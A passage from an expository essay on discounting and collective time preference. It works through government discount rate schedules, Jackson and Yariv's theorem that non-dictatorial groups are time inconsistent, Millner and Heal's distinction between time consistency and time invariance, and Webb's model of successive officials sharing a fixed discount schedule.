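Here p is pure time preference, L is an allowance for catastrophes, g is the expected growth in consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. More than half of the rate therefore comes from expecting future people to be richer. The government leaves this part out for health benefits and uses 1.5 per cent. HM Treasury (2025) announced an independent review of the rates after several stakeholders raised concerns, and published its conclusions on 30 June 2026, so the schedule may change.

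Webb gives the US rate as a constant 2 per cent, from guidance that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2023, but that guidance no longer applies. OMB's director, Vought (2025), revoked it in April 2025 in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* and reinstated the 1992 version. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, OMB had withdrawn its 2023 guidance on regulation two months earlier and brought back the 2003 version. The 2023 guidance had lowered the central rate for regulation from 3 to 2 per cent and dropped a second rate of 7 per cent, as *Circular A-4* explains, so its withdrawal restored the rates of 3 and 7 per cent. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, which covers the costs and savings of regulations under a recent executive order, uses only the 7 per cent rate.

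All these US rates are constant, but they give very different present values. A benefit of $100 million in 50 years is worth about $37 million today at 2 per cent, $23 million at 3 per cent and $3 million at 7 per cent.

### A decision that a review reverses

Suppose that in 2030 British officials compare two flood defences that cost the same. One would prevent £100 million of damage in 2070, and the other £137 million in 2080. Construction will not start for decades, so other officials review the choice in 2050. They apply the same discount rate schedule but count delays from 2050.

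| Year of decision | £100 million in 2070 is worth | £137 million in 2080 is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | £26.5 million | £27.0 million |
| 2050 | £50.3 million | £48.8 million |

In 2030 both dates are more than 30 years away, so officials discount the ten years between them at 3 per cent and choose the later benefit. In 2050 the same ten years fall within the first 30, where the rate is 3.5 per cent, so officials choose the earlier benefit. The choice reverses even though nobody has learned anything about floods or changed their mind about what matters. The schedule is time invariant but not stationary, so it cannot be time consistent.

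At any constant discount rate, the officials of 2050 would confirm the earlier choice. They would also confirm it if the government tied the falling rates to calendar dates, with 3.5 per cent until 2060 and 3 per cent from then until 2105. But the 3 per cent rate would then apply after ten years for a new project in 2050, compared with 30 years for a new project in 2030.

### Why the rate falls when people differ

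A falling rate can result from averaging people who each discount at a constant rate. Suppose two people run a town together. One has a yearly discount factor of 0.99 and the other 0.95, and each of them would stick to her plans if she decided alone. They share the same period utility and rank plans by the average of their two discounted sums, so period utility after d years has the joint weight

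D(d) = ½ · 0.99ᵈ + ½ · 0.95ᵈ

| Delay in years | Patient person's weight | Impatient person's weight | Joint weight | Fall in the joint weight over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.599 | 0.752 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 0.818 | 0.358 | 0.588 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.077 | 0.341 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.006 | 0.186 | 1.1% |

When two people with discount rates of 1 and 5 per cent decide together, their joint rate starts halfway between the two and falls towards 1 per cent. The impatient person hardly cares what happens in 50 years, so the patient one largely decides how they compare year 50 with year 51.

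Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that any such weighted average becomes more patient about later dates if at least two people with different discount factors have some weight. They call this present bias, although it need not involve a special weight for the present moment. If a large population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the joint weight at delay d is 1/(1 + d), which is hyperbolic discounting. Sozou derived the same kind of curve from one person's uncertainty about a hazard rate, and uncertainty about the right discount rate has the same effect. A single official who thinks discount rates of 1 and 5 per cent are equally likely to be right would calculate the weights in the table.

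### Why the group cannot use a single rate

The two people might agree to discount at a constant 3 per cent instead. Suppose someone then offers them a project that gives each of them 6 units of utility now, takes away 60 in year 50 and gives them 100 in year 100.

- The patient person values it at 6 − 60 × 0.605 + 100 × 0.366 = 6.3.
- The impatient person values it at 6 − 60 × 0.077 + 100 × 0.006 = 2.0.
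- With a joint factor of 0.97, the weights are 0.218 for year 50 and 0.048 for year 100, so the project is worth 6 − 60 × 0.218 + 100 × 0.048 = −2.3.

Both of them want the project, but it fails at the rate they agreed on. The impatient person likes the immediate gain and gives little weight to anything later, while the patient one thinks the gain in year 100 makes up for the loss in year 50. At a rate in between, the year-50 loss is still large, but the year-100 gain is discounted too heavily for the two gains to outweigh it.

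Jackson and Yariv show that such a project exists for any constant factor that belongs to no member of the group. A group that discounts at one constant rate and never overrules a unanimous preference must therefore use some member's factor. If no two members share a factor, the group must also adopt that member's period utility, which makes her a dictator. By Koopmans's result, a group that is time consistent in Jackson and Yariv's sense discounts at one constant rate. The theorem as published in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) therefore states that every method of combining utilities that respects unanimity and has no dictator must be time inconsistent.

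Voting leads to a different problem. Suppose three voters have discount factors of 0, ½ and 1, and each can vote either to keep the present plan or to change what everyone gets over three years.

| Plan | Voter with factor 0 | Voter with factor ½ | Voter with factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: +1, −6, +6 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| C: +2, −6, +3 | 2 | −0.25 | −1 |

One majority prefers B to A, another prefers C to B, and a third majority prefers A to C. Each voter's ranking is transitive, but majority rule gives the group a cyclic one.

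### Sixty planners in a laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) examined how people choose on behalf of such a group. Sixty participants each made a series of choices that determined the earnings of three group members. The researchers controlled the members' discount factors by representing periods with tokens of different colors and paying less for the tokens of later periods, so no one had to wait.

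In one pair of choices, participants chose between 105 tokens immediately and 160 a period later, and between the same amounts with both delayed by one more period. The first member had a discount factor of 0.2 and the second 0.9, while the third received 80 tokens regardless of the choice.

| Option | First member | Second member | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 immediately | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
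| 160 after one period | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 after one period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 after two periods | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

A planner who wants the highest total takes the 105 tokens if they are immediate and the 160 if both options are delayed. More than a third of the participants made this pair of choices. Across all choices of this type, three quarters of participants were present-biased, and only one satisfied Jackson and Yariv's test of time consistency. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the others also disliked inequality between the members.

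The experiment is good evidence that people who balance different discount factors violate stationarity. It does not show that they would abandon a plan, because it records choices made at only one time, as a single day's answers from Halevy's students would. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, point out that a test of time consistency would have to give the group the first period's outcome and then ask the planner to choose again between the remaining options.

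### The planner of year 50

Millner and Heal make the same objection to the theorem. Jackson and Yariv give the group one ranking and apply it at every date, so their definition of time consistency combines stationarity with time invariance. A group of people with different discount factors cannot have a stationary ranking unless one of them is a dictator. But if the ranking is not stationary, the group has to give up only one of time invariance and time consistency, and it can choose which.

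For the years from 50 onwards, the year-0 plan of the two people with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95 gives the patient person's utility a weight of ½ × 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.303 and the impatient person's a weight of ½ × 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.038, before any discounting for time after year 50. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.89 and 0.11. A planner who takes over in year 50 can keep these weights or reset them to ½ each.

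Suppose she has to choose between 100 units of utility for both people in year 50 and 102 in year 51.

| Planner | Weights | Value in year 50 of 102 a year later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0, looking ahead | 0.89 and 0.11 | 100.5 | Wait |
| Year 50, keeping the weights | 0.89 and 0.11 | 100.5 | Wait |
| Year 50, resetting the weights | 0.5 and 0.5 | 98.9 | Don't wait |

Millner and Heal prove that this generalizes. If person i has the discount factor βᵢ and starts with a weight of wᵢ, the group's ranking is time consistent if and only if her weight in year τ is

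wᵢ · βᵢ^τ / (w₁ · β₁^τ + w₂ · β₂^τ + …)

It is time invariant if and only if the weights never change. A group cannot meet both conditions unless everyone with any influence has the same discount factor.

Millner and Heal show that the consistent planner's choices can be described without treating the impatient person's shrinking influence as a punishment for impatience. In their description, the planner gives each person a constant weight but counts the utility of her whole life as seen from year 0, including the years that have passed. The impatient person's later years then matter less because, by her own reckoning, they contribute less to her life. Nobody can tell from people's choices whether their welfare at 50 includes what they enjoyed at 20, since both views rank the options still open to them the same way. Their preferences therefore don't settle which property the group should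 have.

### Twins and oil

To decide between the two properties, Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner gives them equal shares.

Suppose Ada and Bertha each get $500,000, which earns no interest. Ada spends 5 per cent of what she has left every year and Bertha spends 1 per cent, as they would if they had logarithmic utility, discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99, and no fixed date by which to spend the money. After ten years Ada has about $299,000 and Bertha has $452,000. A time-invariant planner ignores the past, so she again wants equal shares and moves about $76,000 from Bertha to Ada. A time-consistent planner now gives Bertha a weight of 0.60 and Ada 0.40. These weights equal their shares of the remaining money, so she moves no money.

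Millner and Heal think most people would want Ada to take responsibility for her spending. This seems right, because Ada has had her share and equalizing again would make Bertha pay for Ada's spending. The date of the inheritance is also a natural starting point for measuring what each sister has received. Neither reason depends on a general dislike of changing plans.

Some evidence suggests that real households behave like the consistent planner. Millner and Heal cite a 2014 study by Abi Adams and colleagues that strongly rejected a model in which households are both time consistent and time invariant, but found considerable support for one in which the weights of household members change over time. Adams and colleagues took this as a sign of time inconsistency, but changing weights, unlike fixed ones, keep a household to its plans.

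When a country finds a large oil field, some citizens want to save the oil for later generations and others want to spend the proceeds. In every generation, the living decide how much to extract. Millner and Heal expect them to compromise between their own opinions, without considering what compromise earlier generations would have wanted. If the mix of opinions and the influence of each stay the same across generations, the collective ranking of extraction plans is time invariant, and each generation revises the plans of the one before.

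They offer this only as a description of what countries are likely to do. As a standard for what countries should do, they discuss a ranking that adds up the lifetime utilities of everyone ever born. This ranking is time consistent, but today's citizens would have to set aside their own views on how much later generations should count.

A moral argument also supports invariance when the people change. If half the voters in year 50 are impatient, it would be strange to give their opinions a weight of 0.11 because earlier impatient voters cared little about year 50. Ada lost influence over the remaining money because she had already spent much of hers, but these voters have spent nothing. A government that wanted to keep the old weights would also need to choose a year 0, which is obvious for an inheritance but not for a state that starts new projects every year. If the two people's weights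 had been equal 50 years ago instead of today, they would now be 0.89 and 0.11.

### A common schedule and changing tastes

The planners so far disagree about how to combine other people's utilities. Webb's 2026 model covers officials who disagree about what is worth having at all. The institution fixes the discount schedule, and whoever holds office at date a applies it to her own current utility function, uₐ. Suppose a plan produces outcome c₁ from date a until t₁, c₂ from t₁ until t₂, and so on, with the last outcome, cₙ, continuing forever. She maximizes

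uₐ(c₁) · [1 − R(t₁ − a)] + uₐ(c₂) · [R(t₁ − a) − R(t₂ − a)] + … + uₐ(cₙ) · R(tₙ₋₁ − a)

Here R(d) is the total weight of all time more than d years ahead. It starts at 1 and falls continuously towards 0, and the weight of any period is the amount by which R falls during it. Webb calls R the discount factor, although it covers all the time after a delay and not just one date. R is the same for every official, but uₐ may change completely when someone new takes over.

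For example, let R(d) = 10/(10 + d), which implies a falling discount rate. An official in 2030 loves parks and can improve them either from 2040 to 2050 or from 2050 to 2080. The earlier period has a weight of R(10) − R(20) = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and the later one has a weight of R(20) − R(50) = 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, so she is indifferent. Her successor in 2040 cares only about roads.

| Official | Compares better | During | Weights |
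|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Parks | 2040–2050 or 2050–2080 | 1/6 and 1/6 |
| 2040, same delays | Roads | 2050–2060 or 2060–2090 | 1/6 and 1/6 |
| 2040, same dates | Roads | 2040–2050 or 2050–2080 | 1/2 and 3/10 |

Time tradeoff invariance requires that two periods that matter equally to one official also matter equally to any other official when they come after the same delays. Each official judges the periods by an improvement she values. The two officials satisfy this condition even though they want different things. Time tradeoff consistency requires that two periods that matter equally to one official still matter equally to her successors when the dates stay fixed. The two officials violate this condition, because in 2040 the nearer period counts for more.

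With a constant rate, they would satisfy both. If R halved every 20 years, officials in 2030 and in 2040 would both give the period from 2040 to 2050 as much weight as the period from 2050 to about mid-2065.

Webb defines the comparison more generally, so that the rest of the plan need not stay constant. An official first finds two plans equally good when they have the same mediocre outcome in different periods. The same better outcome then replaces the mediocre one in both plans. If she now prefers one plan, the period in which that plan improved has the greater weight for her. Webb proves that, given some basic conditions on each official's ranking, time tradeoff invariance holds if and only if all the officials use a common schedule in this way. The schedule has a constant rate if and only if time tradeoff consistency also holds.

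He presents time tradeoff invariance as the principle that justifies a fixed schedule. The theorem shows exactly what an institution commits itself to, but an official who doubts she should use her predecessors' schedule has the same reason to doubt the principle. Governments do not always keep to a fixed schedule. The US circular with the 2 per cent rate, for example, lasted 17 months.

The British rate is also harder to separate from utility than the model suggests. Officials apply it to costs and benefits measured in money, and it includes μ, which describes how the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If new officials thought μ should be 1.5 instead of 1, the same formula would give 4.5 per cent, so the change in tastes would have changed the discount schedule.

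Officials may reverse each other's decisions even when the discount rate is constant. Under time tradeoff consistency, officials agree on how much different periods matter, but one who prefers roads to parks may still build roads through the parks. Their rankings of whole plans differ as much as the nobleman's did at 25 and at 40.

Each official in Webb's model behaves as though she would hold power forever, so she does not anticipate such changes. Suppose the official of 2030 can afford either a small park that is open until 2040 or a large one that opens in 2040, and that she values the large one twice as much while it is open. With R(10) = 1/2, the small park is worth 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 to her and the large one 2 × 1/2 = 1, so she chooses the large one. If she foresaw that her successor would turn the site into a road before the large park opened, that park would be worth nothing to her, and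 she would build the small one or look for a contract that her successor could not cancel.
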